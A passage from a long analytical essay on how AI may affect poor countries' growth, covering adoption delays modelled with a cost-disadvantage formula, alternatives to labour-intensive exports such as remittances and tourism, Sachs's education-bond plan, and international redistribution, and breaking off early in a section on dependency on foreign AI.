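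The World Bank's argument that AI is breaking the historical pattern compares early use with wide adoption. ChatGPT drew half its traffic from middle-income countries within six months, whereas poorer countries lagged by 80 years in widely adopting the steam engine, 40 for electricity and 20 for the internet. The like-for-like figure for the internet is six years, the time by which developing countries trailed in getting 3% of their population online. Cutting six years to five months is still a remarkable change, but it is weak evidence of how soon AI will change what poor countries produce. The internet took far longer to change their production than to reach its first users there.

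Technologies take time to come into wide use because other things must be in place first. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings before electric motors paid off, and offices took years to reorganise around computers. AI needs steady power, internet access, digital records and people who can check its work. In Asia and the Pacific, only one in four city dwellers and fewer than one in five rural people can use basic spreadsheet functions, according to Philip Schellekens (2025), UNDP's chief economist for the region.

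Schellekens predicts that two gaps will drive countries apart. The "capability gap" is the difference in how much countries gain, because rich economies capture the productivity boom while latecomers lack the digital systems to join in. The "vulnerability gap" is the difference in how well they cope with the damage. A rich government can pay to retrain a clerk who loses her job, but Vietnam or the Philippines would face the same losses with much less money. UNDP calls the combined result the Next Great Divergence, a reference to the era when industrial Europe pulled away from the rest of the world.

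The gains also depend on what a country makes. Schellekens puts AI's productivity gains at 3 to 5% in finance and under 1% in agriculture, so a farming economy that adopted AI as fast as Singapore would still gain less. The argument is sensible, but Schellekens does not measure the combined effect of these forces on income.

### How a cost disadvantage becomes a delay

Latham-Proença, who also wrote the essay predicting that the labour-intensive export model will probably stop working, uses a model of automation to try to quantify the delay. The automation model, published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in August 2026, treats an economy as a long list of necessary tasks. Firms give each task to people or machines, whichever costs less per item. Machine costs fall at a steady rate, so machines take over one task after another.

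A poor country automates each task later, for two reasons. Its workers cost less per item, so machines have more to beat. And machines cost more to run there, because loans are expensive, dollars are scarce, tariffs raise prices, the power fails and engineers are hard to find. Multiplying the two effects gives the country's relative cost disadvantage, R. The delay in years is

D = h × log₂(R)

where h is the number of years in which machine costs halve. The logarithm counts how many halvings it takes to cancel the disadvantage. A tenfold disadvantage takes about 3.3 halvings. If each takes three years, the delay is about ten years.

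The poor country follows the same path as the leaders ten years later, and this delay is the same for every task, however hard the task is to automate. R is much smaller than the wage gap because it compares unit labour costs.

The formula helps explain why chatbots and robots spread so differently. By one estimate, the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls at least tenfold each year, so a tenfold disadvantage lasts no more than a year. Robots, power lines and factory buildings get cheaper far more slowly. If their costs halve every six years, the same disadvantage lasts about twenty years.

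It also shows that governments can't remove all of the delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that machines cost twice as much to run in a poor country and labour there costs a fifth as much per item, so R = 10. With h at three years, cheap labour accounts for about seven of the ten years of delay and expensive machines for the other three. Better power and cheaper loans can remove those three years. The seven years from cheap labour remain because firms sensibly keep workers who cost less than machines. Pushing those firms to automate early would gain little, as Benzell and colleagues found for India in their simulation.

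Latham-Proença sets the delay at ten years in the central case, based partly on the formula with R = 10 and h = 3. The estimate is also based on recent digital technologies, where late adopters trailed by six to eight years, plus a few years for less intensive use. The adoption lag is better evidence than the formula, since nobody has measured R or h for the whole economy. Delays of 15 or 20 years are also quite possible.

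### How a delay becomes an income gap

The next step turns automation into growth. Output in the model is

Y = (K ÷ f)^f × (A × L ÷ (1 − f))^(1−f)

where f is the share of tasks that machines do, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and A is their productivity. While people still do some necessary tasks, extra machines add less and less. As f approaches 1 those diminishing returns disappear, and growth depends on how quickly machines can produce more machines.

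In the central case, the leading economies go from their present share of automation to full automation in 15 years, slowly at first and again near the end. Their growth rises from 2% a year to 18%. To estimate growth at partial automation, Latham-Proença adds 5 percentage points to each rate for machines that wear out, giving 7% and 23%, and assumes that each equal step in automation multiplies the rate by the same ratio. Automating half of the tasks that people now do gives the square root of 7% × 23%, or 12.7%. Subtracting the 5 points leaves growth of 7.7%. AI's boost to growth, B, is then 5.7 percentage points, compared with 16 under full automation.

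The model then compares two versions of the same poor country. One receives the boost when the leaders do, and the other receives it D years later. While the boost is still building up, the version without the delay grows faster every year. Once both have the full boost they grow at the same rate, and the ratio of their incomes settles at

e^(B × D)

With B at 0.16 and D at 10, the ratio is e^1.6, or 4.95. The version without the delay is almost five times as rich 25 years after the boom begins. The table gives the final ratio for other boosts and delays.

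| AI's effect on growth | Boost (B) | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 16 points | 2.23 | 4.95 | 24.53 |
| Three-quarters of tasks automated | 10.1 points | 1.66 | 2.74 | 7.51 |
| Half of tasks automated | 5.7 points | 1.33 | 1.77 | 3.12 |
| World Bank's most optimistic case for rich economies | 2.4 points | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.62 |

The first three rows use the model's settings. The last row applies the model's formula to a World Bank scenario in which AI raises the potential growth of advanced economies in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year. It assumes the boost lasts.

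The 4.95 is the ratio between a poor country's income without the delay and its income with it, not the gap between rich and poor countries. The country gets much richer in both cases. Latham-Proença starts from an income of $4,200 a person and ordinary growth of 2.5% a year. After 25 years, income reaches about $21,800 with a ten-year delay and about $108,000 without one. With no AI boom at all, it would reach about $7,800. The delayed country would grow by an average of 6.6% a year, roughly East Asia's pace since 1990. Income in the leading economies would rise about 23-fold, so their income relative to the delayed country's would rise by a factor of about 4.4.

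In valuing its grants, Coefficient Giving treats 1% more income for one person for one year as worth $500. By that measure, the ten-year delay is equivalent to losing 1.9 billion lives, and shortening it by one year would save the equivalent of 115 million. Latham-Proença calls the central number "too fragile for a literal bet" and puts more trust in the general point that fast growth at the frontier turns even a short delay into a large gap. The table supports that point, but it also shows that the size of the loss depends heavily on B.

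The model leaves out trade, capital flows, migration and who owns the machines, so no country in it can lose export orders or invest its savings in a rich region's robots. A country like Bangladesh would face the delay on top of any effect that automation abroad has on its exports.

### Can a late country make up the ground?

In the model, the gap stops growing but never closes, because AI is assumed to raise the growth rate permanently. If AI instead gave economies one large boost and growth then returned to normal, the late country would catch up completely.

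Suppose that AI doubled a country's income over 15 years at a steady pace and then had no further effect. If AI arrived ten years late, the country would fall behind for the first decade, by the end of which it would have been about 59% richer without the delay. That gap would hold for five years and then shrink to nothing by year 25. The lost income would matter a great deal to people who were poor at the time, but the delay would not lower the country's income permanently.

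Latham-Proença describes two other possible outcomes. If AI keeps speeding up the research that improves it, the boost and the gap both keep growing. If poor countries start to grow faster than rich ones after the boom, the gap closes. That would require growth to come mainly from ideas that anyone can copy for free, such as a published drug formula or an open-weight model, and less from machines that somebody has to buy. Solow expected convergence because capital earns most where it is scarce, but this would no longer help close the gap once machines worked without people.

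### Where the 18% comes from

The model's largest number is an import. Growth of 18% a year comes from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a study of economies in which machines can do all human work. Each dollar of machines there produces 50 cents of output a year, a tenth of the machines wear out annually, and households choose how much to save. The growth rate is

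(0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.18

where 0.04 is how strongly people prefer income now to income later, and the 2 measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With such high returns they invest 56% of everything the economy produces.

The 18% growth rate depends heavily on that share. If people invested a quarter of output instead, the same machines would give growth of 0.25 × 0.50 − 0.10, or only 2.5% a year. Latham-Proença acknowledges that other combinations of investment and machine productivity could also produce 18%, and describes the figure as a published benchmark, not a forecast.

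The assumption is harder to accept for the poor country, which in the model gets the same boost as the leaders once the delay is over. A country with an income of a few thousand dollars a person is unlikely to invest half of it, so foreigners would have to supply much of the money. Output might then grow at the full rate while a large part of the profits went abroad.

Full automation would also require robots to build houses, sew shirts, harvest cassava and assemble more robots, and they still can't sew at a competitive cost. If AI automated only office work, growth in rich countries would rise by much less. The cost of delay in Latham-Proença's central case therefore depends on the assumption that machines take over nearly everything within about 15 years.

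Most economists expect far less. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, which the World Bank cites, is that AI will raise American productivity by only 0.66% in total over a decade. Surveys of firms point to somewhat larger gains. Among 12,000 European companies, adopting AI raised output per worker by an average of 4% between 2019 and 2024. UNDP suggests that AI could add around 2 percentage points to annual growth once countries use it at scale. In the formula above, a ten-year delay would then cost about 22% of income.

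The low estimates also have a weakness. Acemoglu multiplied the gains workers made on particular tasks by those tasks' share of the economy, so his result depends on what AI could do when the studies were done. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so an estimate based on the chatbots of 2023 has probably missed a good deal. A boost of several points a year seems possible, but 16 points would take much more than better software.

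### Countries that never finish adopting

A fixed delay is in one way an optimistic assumption, because it implies that poor countries eventually adopt a technology as widely as rich ones did. In Comin and Mestieri's data, many countries' adoption curves stayed permanently lower. Parello and Venturini estimate that countries with less than about a quarter of American capital per worker can't absorb the leading country's technology, which also suggests that some may never catch up.

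A lasting shortfall in automation would cost more than a delay. Suppose the leaders automate everything and grow by 18% a year, while a poor country never automates more than half and its growth rises by only 5.7 points. Its growth would then trail by about 10 points a year indefinitely, and the income gap would double roughly every seven years. Latham-Proença accepts that no value of D can represent this. Adding a few years to the delay allows for it conservatively.

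The World Bank also projects that poorer countries will still be behind in AI use in 2055. In its baseline, the gap between rich and poorer countries in the share of people using AI widens from 24 percentage points to 46 by 2035. By 2055, 95% of people in high-income countries use AI, compared with 75% in the others. In a faster scenario both groups reach 95%, but the Bank thinks poorer countries are unlikely to increase their use that quickly. These projections cover ChatGPT use, and gaps in the use of technology in production have usually been wider.

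### Could AI let countries skip stages?

Leapfrogging is the hope that a late country can go straight to the new technology without building the old one first. Many Africans bought mobile phones without having had a landline. In Kenya, the mobile-money service M-PESA now uses AI to judge the creditworthiness of 18 million people who had no bank account.

Leapfrogging worked for phones because a mobile mast costs less than running a wire to every house. A new technology helps a country skip a stage when it needs less supporting equipment than the one it replaces. AI advice over a phone needs less, since it can reach a village that has no doctor or agronomist, but an automated factory needs more capital and steadier power than a row of sewing machines. Poor countries could therefore leapfrog in services and still fall behind in manufacturing.

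Large profits might also make adoption faster than any in the historical record. Comin and Mestieri measured lags for tractors, telephones and other technologies that offered ordinary returns. Latham-Proença expects much higher returns to shorten the delay where firms lack only a reason to adopt. Higher returns won't help much where firms lack electricity, dollars or engineers, or where manufacturers sell their robots to high-wage countries first. Schellekens also allows that AI might let poor countries leapfrog, but expects the forces driving countries apart to be stronger.

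### The World Bank's lifeline

The most hopeful case comes from the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), which announced the Bank's main report of the year. Developing economies are growing at their slowest average rate in three decades, but the report finds that AI could let them do in ten years what might otherwise take a century, provided that their governments quickly improve power, connectivity, skills and institutions. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, calls AI a lifeline that these countries should seize quickly, and says they can benefit without large models or big data centres.

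The World Bank's strategy is "adopt, adapt, advance". Countries first adopt existing tools, then adapt them to local languages, laws and conditions. The Bank expects the largest gains from this second step. Building frontier AI comes last, if at all, because of its cost. The biggest American technology companies will spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. A few countries have begun to build their own models, such as Sarvam in India and Falcon in the United Arab Emirates, but for most that is a distant aim.

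Adapting AI has become cheap. In 2022 the smallest model that could match the original ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned. By 2024 the smallest had 3.8 billion. The price of using a model of that quality fell from about $20 to a few cents for the same amount of text. The World Bank uses the term "small AI" for tools built for places with little power or connectivity. Some run on a phone with no internet connection, while others let people text or call a large model in a distant data centre.

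Some of these tools work well. In a randomised trial in Ghana, pupils who used Rori, a maths tutor that works by text message, for two half-hour sessions a week gained nearly a year of extra learning in eight months, for about $5 each. Nuru, an app that runs offline, diagnosed diseased cassava leaves more accurately than government farm advisers. In a trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers who could ask a Swahili chatbot questions sought care more often than those who couldn't.

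AI tools can fail when they are not adapted to the places that use them. One tool in a Nigerian clinic recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned from medical practice in rich countries. A program that screens for eye disease in diabetics rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training images. Good evidence is also scarce, as only 0.2% of published articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

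The successes are mostly in public services and will take time to affect growth. A child in Ghana who learns more maths in 2026 may earn more in the late 2030s. Results for businesses are less even. When researchers gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser over WhatsApp, it helped firms that were already doing well but not struggling ones, whose owners found it hard to choose and apply good advice.

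AI doesn't speed up convergence in the World Bank's growth scenarios. In the most optimistic one, it raises annual growth from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing economies, but from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies. The developing economies' growth lead falls from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, so they catch up less than half as fast, even though their people are better off. The Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains to slower adoption and one-third to the kinds of jobs people do. Governments can change adoption sooner than they can change the mix of jobs. A Bank model of Poland's economy suggests that a country that adopts AI late permanently loses some of the gains.

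Many poor countries are badly placed to adopt AI. Nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, more than two-thirds have no reliable internet connection, and almost 90% of ten-year-olds in the region can't read a simple text. Of the world's 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026.

Small AI could still shorten the longer delay. Machines are expensive to run in poor countries partly because engineers are scarce, and AI could supply some of the missing expertise. In Latham-Proença's formula, halving a country's cost disadvantage always shortens the delay by one halving period, which is three years in the central case. That would cut the final gap from 4.95 to about 3.1. An AI system that talked a Zambian technician through repairing a packing machine would help reduce the cost disadvantage, though she would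 still need spare parts and electricity.

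## What poor countries could live on instead

Garment factories and call centres each earned hard currency, employed large numbers of people and taught them skills. The fourth of the six claims about AI is that poor countries have no other income to replace those exports. *Under Development* concludes that every proposed replacement fails to do at least one of these three things. The table gives its results, adjusted where other evidence conflicts with them.

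| Replacement | Hard currency | Jobs at home | Rising output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data labelling | Some, at falling pay | Tens of thousands in the main hubs | Little |
| Farm exports and processing | Yes | Many on farms, few in processing | Yes, but farms then need fewer people |
| Tourism, crafts and film | Yes, though much of it goes back out | Many, in countries with something to sell | Slow |
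| Hosting data centres | Little so far | 100 to 200 per large campus | Little for local workers |
| Energy and minerals | Yes, if buyers commit | Few | Yes, for those few |
| Workers abroad | More than any other | None directly | Mostly abroad, some at home |

### Work and goods that machines can't easily copy

Data labelling means preparing the examples AI models learn from, such as by drawing boxes around pedestrians in a video or ranking a chatbot's answers. Foreign clients pay for it in hard currency. But people can learn the simpler tasks quickly, so buyers go wherever workers accept the lowest pay. In the Philippine city of Cagayan de Oro, pay per task halved after 2022 as the platform Remotasks moved projects to Kenya, Nigeria and Venezuela. In March 2024, Remotasks closed in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan.

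Labellers also make their own work less necessary, since each correction improves the model. The remaining demand is shifting to doctors, lawyers and scientists, who are more numerous in rich countries. In September 2025 the American company xAI laid off about 500 general labellers, a third of its data team, to hire specialists.

Farm exports do better. Kenya sells more than $800 million of cut flowers a year, and the industry employs well over 100,000 people. That is roughly 125 workers per $1 million of exports, compared with 100 for Bangladeshi clothes. But the market for flowers is small, and Kenya would have to sell about 40 times as many to employ as many people as Bangladesh's garment factories do.

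Food has a similar limit, because people don't eat twice as much when it gets cheaper. Half to two-thirds of workers in most low-income countries already farm. If output per farm worker rises by 4% a year and sales by 2%, farms need about 2% fewer workers each year. Processing crops earns more per kilo but employs few people. Madagascar exports only a fifth of its 100,000 tons of lychees, and freeze-drying could turn the rest into a product worth $30 a kilo, but the planned factory would employ hundreds of people in a country of thirty million.

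Tourism earned Africa $42.6 billion in 2024, or 41% of its service exports, and it should grow if AI makes some people much richer. But that is only about a sixth of the $246 billion India earns from IT exports. Under Development puts the share at a seventh, which fits the Indian industry's total revenue, including sales within India.

On small islands, more than half of each tourist dollar leaves again to pay for imported food, foreign-owned hotels and foreign airlines. Output per worker in tourism also hardly rises, because guests at a luxury lodge are partly paying for the number of staff. Rwanda can charge $1,500 for a permit to visit its gorillas, but the number of gorillas limits how many it can sell. Sales of handmade textiles and art are limited too, because buyers value them for being scarce and slow to make.

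The economist Jeffrey Sachs, who wrote the FII Institute essay on AI-led growth, expects more from music and film. Nigeria's film industry contributed about $1.4 billion to GDP in 2023–24 and employed more than a million people, including caterers and drivers, but that is only about $1,400 a year per worker. Sub-Saharan Africa's whole music industry was worth about $600 million in 2024, or 1.5% of Bangladesh's garment exports, though it is growing by 24% a year. Much of this money comes from local audiences, so it brings in no foreign currency. The $1.36 billion that Sachs cites for Bollywood, for example, is its box office within India.

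### Selling power, land and minerals

Poor countries could sell electricity, land and sunshine to the AI industry by hosting data centres, which some American towns don't want. Over three months in early 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed more than 75 American projects worth about $130 billion. But a large campus employs only 100 to 200 people, and most of the profit goes to the operator.

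Most data centres in Africa don't export anything. Foreign data centres hold over 80% of African data, so a new one in Lagos mainly wins back business from Nigerian banks and phone companies. Replacing an import saves dollars just as an export earns them, although Under Development counts this as a failure. Nigeria spends an estimated $850 million a year on foreign cloud services, but hosting at home would save less than that because the chips still come from abroad. Hosting might also give a country something to trade for access to AI, though this would add more to its bargaining power than to its income.

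Poor countries rarely have spare electricity for long. Ethiopia earned about $220 million in its best year by selling surplus hydropower to bitcoin miners. Ethiopian homes and firms soon needed the power, and within three years the government began winding down the contracts.

Exporters of clean energy have struggled to find committed buyers. Namibia planned a $10 billion project to make hydrogen products for Europe, but the German utility RWE, its most important prospective customer, withdrew without signing a binding contract. Worldwide, companies have announced projects that would make 37 million tons of low-emission hydrogen a year by 2030, but they have financed or built only about a ninth of that capacity. Britain refused to back a cable from Morocco that would have supplied 8% of its electricity at roughly half the price of power from its new nuclear plant. The government objected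 that the power would not be "home-grown".

A country can avoid this problem by using its energy or minerals to make goods that are easy to ship. A plant in the Namibian desert has made iron with clean energy since 2025. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel in 2020 to force companies to process it there, and its exports of processed nickel have since grown several times over, though the smelters are Chinese-owned and damage the environment. Few countries control enough of a mineral to copy Indonesia. These industries also create few jobs, and the Namibian plant employs only dozens of people.

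Mineral wealth can also make politics worse. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* describes the resource curse, in which an elite that lives off minerals has little reason to build institutions that help everyone else prosper. If machines do the mining, the government doesn't even need miners. Whoever controls the state collects the money, which makes a coup more tempting. Foreigners also own much of the wealth, including about half of South Africa's natural resources, according to Trammell and Patel.

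### Sending workers abroad

Remittances, the money migrants send to their families, bring in far more than any other item in the table. The newsletter Under Development puts them at about $654 billion for poor countries in 2024, and the World Bank's *Cutting the cost of sending money home* gives $653 billion, out of $856 billion worldwide. Remittances to developing countries exceeded foreign investment and aid combined in both 2023 and 2024, according to UN DESA's *Monthly Briefing on the World Economic Situation and Prospects* (2025).

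Remittances matter most to the poorest countries. The World Bank's *Tracking the changing role of foreign direct investment and remittances* reports that countries eligible for the Bank's cheapest loans received $189 billion from migrants in 2024 and $66.3 billion from foreign investors. In Tonga and Tajikistan, remittances can reach 40% of GDP. Remittances are also steadier than foreign investment. During the pandemic, foreign investment in poor countries other than China fell by more than 30%, while recorded remittances fell by 1.6%.

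People earn so much more abroad mainly because of where they work. In *The Place Premium*, Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett used wage data on over two million people in 43 countries to compare workers in the United States with workers elsewhere who had the same country of birth, country and years of schooling, experience and sex. They used five methods to correct for the possibility that people who emigrate are more capable or driven than those who stay. They estimate that a Nigerian man earns about eight times as much in the United States as he would in Nigeria. For the median country the ratio is about four, according to Under Development.

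AI could make moving abroad even more valuable for workers from poor countries. If AI makes Americans richer but can't bathe an elderly parent, families will compete to hire people who can. The American government expects home health and personal care to add 740,000 jobs, more than any other occupation, and a third of the country's home-care workers are already foreign-born.

The Argument expects the opposite. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI would start applying for care work, and voters would see less reason to admit foreigners. The strongest public case for immigration is that the economy needs the workers, and that case weakens as demand for labour falls. Which effect is larger depends on how soon robots can do care work and how many displaced office workers are willing to do it, and there is little evidence yet on either.

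Governments can restrict migration even when employers want foreign workers. Britain let care homes recruit abroad from 2022, and more than 220,000 workers came. In 2024 the government barred new care workers from bringing their children and partners, and in mid-2025 it stopped accepting new applicants from overseas, although care employers still had over 100,000 vacancies.

Host economies can also falter. Workers in the six Gulf monarchies sent home a record $161 billion in 2025, compared with $107 billion from the United States (Pereira, *GCC remittances hit record $161 billion in 2025, highest globally*). After war hit the region, the World Bank forecast that Gulf economies would shrink by 4.3% in 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *World Bank warns Gulf economies face severe contraction amid regional war*). The IMF forecast a fall of 4.8%, according to Hayat and Siddiqui (2026) in *Gulf Recession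 Forecast Puts Pakistan's Remittance Lifeline at Risk*.

The number of jobs is a more basic limit. The World Health Organization expects the world to need 4 million more nurses and midwives by 2030, while 1.2 billion young people will enter the workforce in developing countries over the next decade. Even if migrants filled all of those nursing jobs, they would make up only about one in 300 of the new workers. Many of the jobs are also in the countries that would send the nurses, since Africa alone is expected to be short of 6.1 million health workers of all kinds.

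### Did migration develop the Philippines?

The Philippines is the usual evidence that migration doesn't lead to industrial growth. Its government has organised work abroad since 1974, and migrants sent home about $40 billion in 2024, slightly more than the $38 billion its outsourcing industry earned that year. Yet the country has had nothing like Korea's take-off. *Under Development* gives two reasons. Families spend most of the money on daily needs and housing instead of investing it in firms. And when so many dollars come in, the peso rises, which makes the country's other exports more expensive.

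The best counterexample, also from the Philippines, is *Abundance from Abroad* (Khanna, Murathanoglu and colleagues, 2026), which used the 1997 Asian financial crisis to study how extra migrant income affected the places migrants came from. Each Philippine province had sent workers to a different mix of countries, and the crisis changed those countries' exchange rates by different amounts. As an invented example, suppose two provinces each received $100 a person from abroad before the crisis. If one province's workers were mainly in a country whose currency rose by 50% against the peso, and the other's were mainly in a country whose currency rose by 10%, the peso value of the first province's income from abroad would rise by 40 percentage points more, through luck alone.

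In the lucky provinces, the initial gains in migrant income grew six-fold over time. Families invested in schooling, which accounts for 19.7% of the long-run rise in income, and later migrants were more skilled. About three-quarters of the long-run gain came from income earned inside the Philippines.

Both accounts can be right. A strong peso hurts exporters in every province, so a comparison between provinces can't detect the damage. Remittances may have made migrant provinces richer while making it harder for the country to industrialise. Under Development therefore underrates migration's effect on learning, but fifty years of migration didn't build an industry that could employ most Filipinos.

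Migrants who return can have a larger effect, as when engineers came home from Silicon Valley and started Taiwan's chip industry. Cheaper transfers would also help a little. Sending money costs about 6% on average, and 4% through digital services. If migrants had sent all $653 billion at the lower rate, families would have kept about $13 billion more.

### Sachs's plan

*Under Development* requires a single industry to do what garments did. Sachs thinks different industries can share that role. He accepts that AI and robots will end growth through cheap-labour factories, and in his plan some industries earn a country's dollars while others employ its people.

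In the plan, AI raises output in farming, mining and factories that process local materials, such as battery plants near lithium mines. Those sectors earn foreign currency but employ fewer and fewer people. Tourism, film, remote office work and workers abroad bring in the rest of the foreign currency. Most people work in construction, health care, teaching and city services, where Africa and South Asia have huge unmet needs and machines have trouble replacing people.

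A garment factory turned dollars into wages without the government's help, because it had to pay its workers. A lithium mine run by machines does not, so the government must tax it and use the money to pay teachers and nurses. The Argument's resource curse affects this step. Botswana has managed its diamond money fairly well, but many governments have done much worse with oil, and a plan that suits Botswana may fail where officials can steal the royalties.

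Education is the largest expense. Sachs estimates that good schooling for every child costs at least 10% of GDP in a low-income country, compared with about 4% in a rich one, because poor countries have more children and qualified teachers are expensive relative to other workers. He proposes that governments issue education bonds, backed by development banks and repaid over thirty years or more. In a model of a typical low-income African country, public debt rises to about 120% of GDP in the 2040s and returns to zero by 2063. The economy grows by about 8% a year over forty years, compared with 4.7% without the extra schooling. At those rates it ends up about 3.5 times as large as it would have been.

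The bonds depend on graduates earning enough to repay them through taxes. Sachs puts the return on education at 15 to 20% a year, partly because each extra year of school has typically raised earnings by about 12%. But AI is already reducing graduate hiring for some office jobs, and past returns may not last. Public-sector jobs don't solve this. A teacher on the state payroll pays tax out of money the state gave her, so her taxes alone can't repay the bond. The extra revenue has to come from private firms, mines or people working abroad.

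Sachs would therefore tax some of the people who leave. Under the "Diaspora Education Contribution", nurses, doctors, teachers and engineers who trained at public expense would pay a surcharge on their wages in rich countries, up to the cost of their training. The host country would collect it, as some countries already do with social-security contributions under treaties. Rich countries would have to agree, though they gain from recruiting nurses whose training another country paid for.

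Sachs's plan relies partly on two industries with poor prospects: green hydrogen exports, which buyers have been slow to commit to, and remote office work, which AI is good at. Its central idea, that a country doesn't need one industry that does everything, is sounder. But a country without such an industry needs a government good enough to connect several different ones.

### Growth through the home market

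Dani Rodrik and Joseph Stiglitz argue that poor countries should raise productivity in the services that already employ most of their people, such as shops, transport, repair and care, because factories will no longer hire enough workers. These services can provide jobs for many people more easily than any export can. Korinek and Stiglitz make a similar case for health care, elderly care and education. They want governments to help, because most firms providing these services are too small to pay for adapting AI to their needs.

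They also want governments to steer which technologies firms adopt. A poor country could encourage machines that make workers more useful and avoid subsidising those that replace them. AI could advise farmers on planting and fertiliser for a particular field, and online markets could let small farmers bypass the middlemen who take much of the price. Digital payments would also help the state collect taxes. A taxi app, for example, records fares that a driver with a cash box might not declare.

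Paying for imports is the main obstacle. Suppose a country with an income of $100 imports $30 of goods and exports $30 of goods. Its income grows by 5% a year through better local services, and its imports grow at the same rate, but its exports grow by only 2%. After ten years its income is $163, its imports are $49 and its exports are $37. It then needs $12 a year, or 7.5% of its income, from somewhere else. Remittances could cover that in some countries. Others would have to borrow until lenders refused, or grow more slowly.

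Growth through the home market is easiest for countries that can replace some imports. Solar panels cut fuel imports, and better farming cuts grain imports. The Argument allows that cheap AI could help by replacing imported expertise. But AI is often imported too, and as Levy Yeyati showed, paying for it can leave a country needing more exports than before.

Local services also offer fewer chances to learn than exporting did. Shirt exporters learned by having to satisfy demanding foreign buyers, while a small-town barber competes with the barber next door. AI advice might partly replace what foreign buyers taught, although the AI adviser in Kenya did little for struggling firms.

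Poor countries can get some of AI's benefits, like the maths tutor in Ghana, without export success. Sachs expects diagnostic tools to let village health workers screen for dozens of illnesses that now require a specialist. A correct diagnosis that costs a few cents adds almost nothing to GDP, so living standards could rise faster than income. Still, a patient who learns she has diabetes needs insulin, and most poor countries have to buy it with foreign currency.

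### Sharing the gains across borders

Rich countries could pay poor countries that can't earn enough. Trammell and Patel argue that in a fully automated economy, only a global, steeply progressive tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme. A country can't impose such a tax alone, because investors would move their money elsewhere.

Automation makes it easier for capital to escape taxes. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital, one raises its tax on capital, and all new investment goes to the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country needs about eight years to end up with twice as much capital as the other. If capital earns 100%, it needs less than a year. The country that attracts most of the new investment might also grow too powerful for others to punish. Trammell and Patel hope AI will help governments monitor each other and keep their promises,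 but they call redistribution between countries "even more utopian".

Korinek and Stiglitz also point out that a government can tax those who gain from AI at home and compensate those who lose, but no system does that across borders. They would like proposals for a universal basic income to cover everyone in the world, but the cost puts that a long way off. Giving $1 a day to each of the roughly 6.6 billion people in developing countries would cost about $2.4 trillion a year, nearly four times what migrants send home.

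Their other proposals would let poor countries keep more of what they earn. One is to divide a multinational's worldwide profit between countries by formula, so that it can't book the profit in a tax haven. How much a poor country collected would depend heavily on the formula. Suppose an AI company makes $100 billion in profit, and a poor country has 3% of its users but 1% of its sales. With a 25% tax, the country would collect $250 million if the formula counted sales and $750 million if it counted users.

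Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest that developing countries set up a joint competition authority, because individual governments are too weak to restrain the largest technology companies. Shorter patents in poor countries would spread inventions sooner at little cost to inventors, who earn most of their profit in rich countries. But AI companies can protect their methods through secrecy instead of patents, so spreading those methods would also require them to disclose some of their algorithms.

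None of this existed in late 2026. The nearest thing was a United Nations tax treaty that governments were still negotiating. *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (Saadoun, 2026) presents it as a chance to tax technology companies properly. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that governments might tax AI companies to fund a basic income (Hogg, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*). But the revenue from a national tax on an American company would normally go to Americans. The AI Pledge for Humanity, which asks people who profit from AI to share their gains, has more than 1,000 signatures but no power to make anyone pay.

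International schemes for AI are small and mostly offer skills and computing power instead of income. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries gain access to AI, according to UN News' *Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits all* (2026). Migrants send home that much in less than two days. The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that Guterres was still preparing recommendations for the fund months later, though more than 20 countries had named centres for a training network.

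The UN Secretary-General's ideas for financing AI capacity building were all voluntary, such as bonds that donors would repay later and debt forgiveness in return for spending on AI skills, as Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes. NextBillion's *The AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026) describes a programme that the African Development Bank and UNDP have started to speed up AI adoption in Africa. In November 2026 a summit in Barbados proposed regional pools of AI chips that poor countries could share. It ended with a call for more investment, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports, but no money was committed.

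The Argument objects that large, lasting transfers from rich countries to poor ones have little precedent. Voters rarely support welfare payments to foreigners, and AI gives them no new reason to. The objection is strong but not decisive, because with very fast growth, aid could rise greatly without taking a larger share of rich countries' income. In Latham-Proença's central case, incomes in the leading economies rise about 23-fold in 25 years, so the same share would provide about 23 times as much aid. But rich countries could stop giving at any time. Britain opened and closed its visa route for care workers within about three years, and a parliament can cut an aid budget just as quickly.

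## When reliance on foreign AI becomes dependency

A poor country can lose a foreign service it pays for as quickly as it can lose aid, if the seller or the seller's government cuts off the supply. Every country takes this risk because it imports things it needs. Germany buys almost all of its oil abroad, and hardly anyone calls Germany a dependency. The fifth of the six claims about AI is that relying on foreign AI without leverage is dependency, and that claim needs a definition of dependency that excludes ordinary trade.

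### What makes an import dangerous

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman examined how trade can make one country dependent on another. A government can interrupt trade, or threaten to, because it controls its borders and has authority over its own firms. *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) restates this argument. The threat works when a stoppage would hurt the other country more, which Hirschman called the "influence effect". In the 1930s, for example, Germany bought crops from south-eastern Europe on terms that nobody else would match, until those countries had few other places to sell them.

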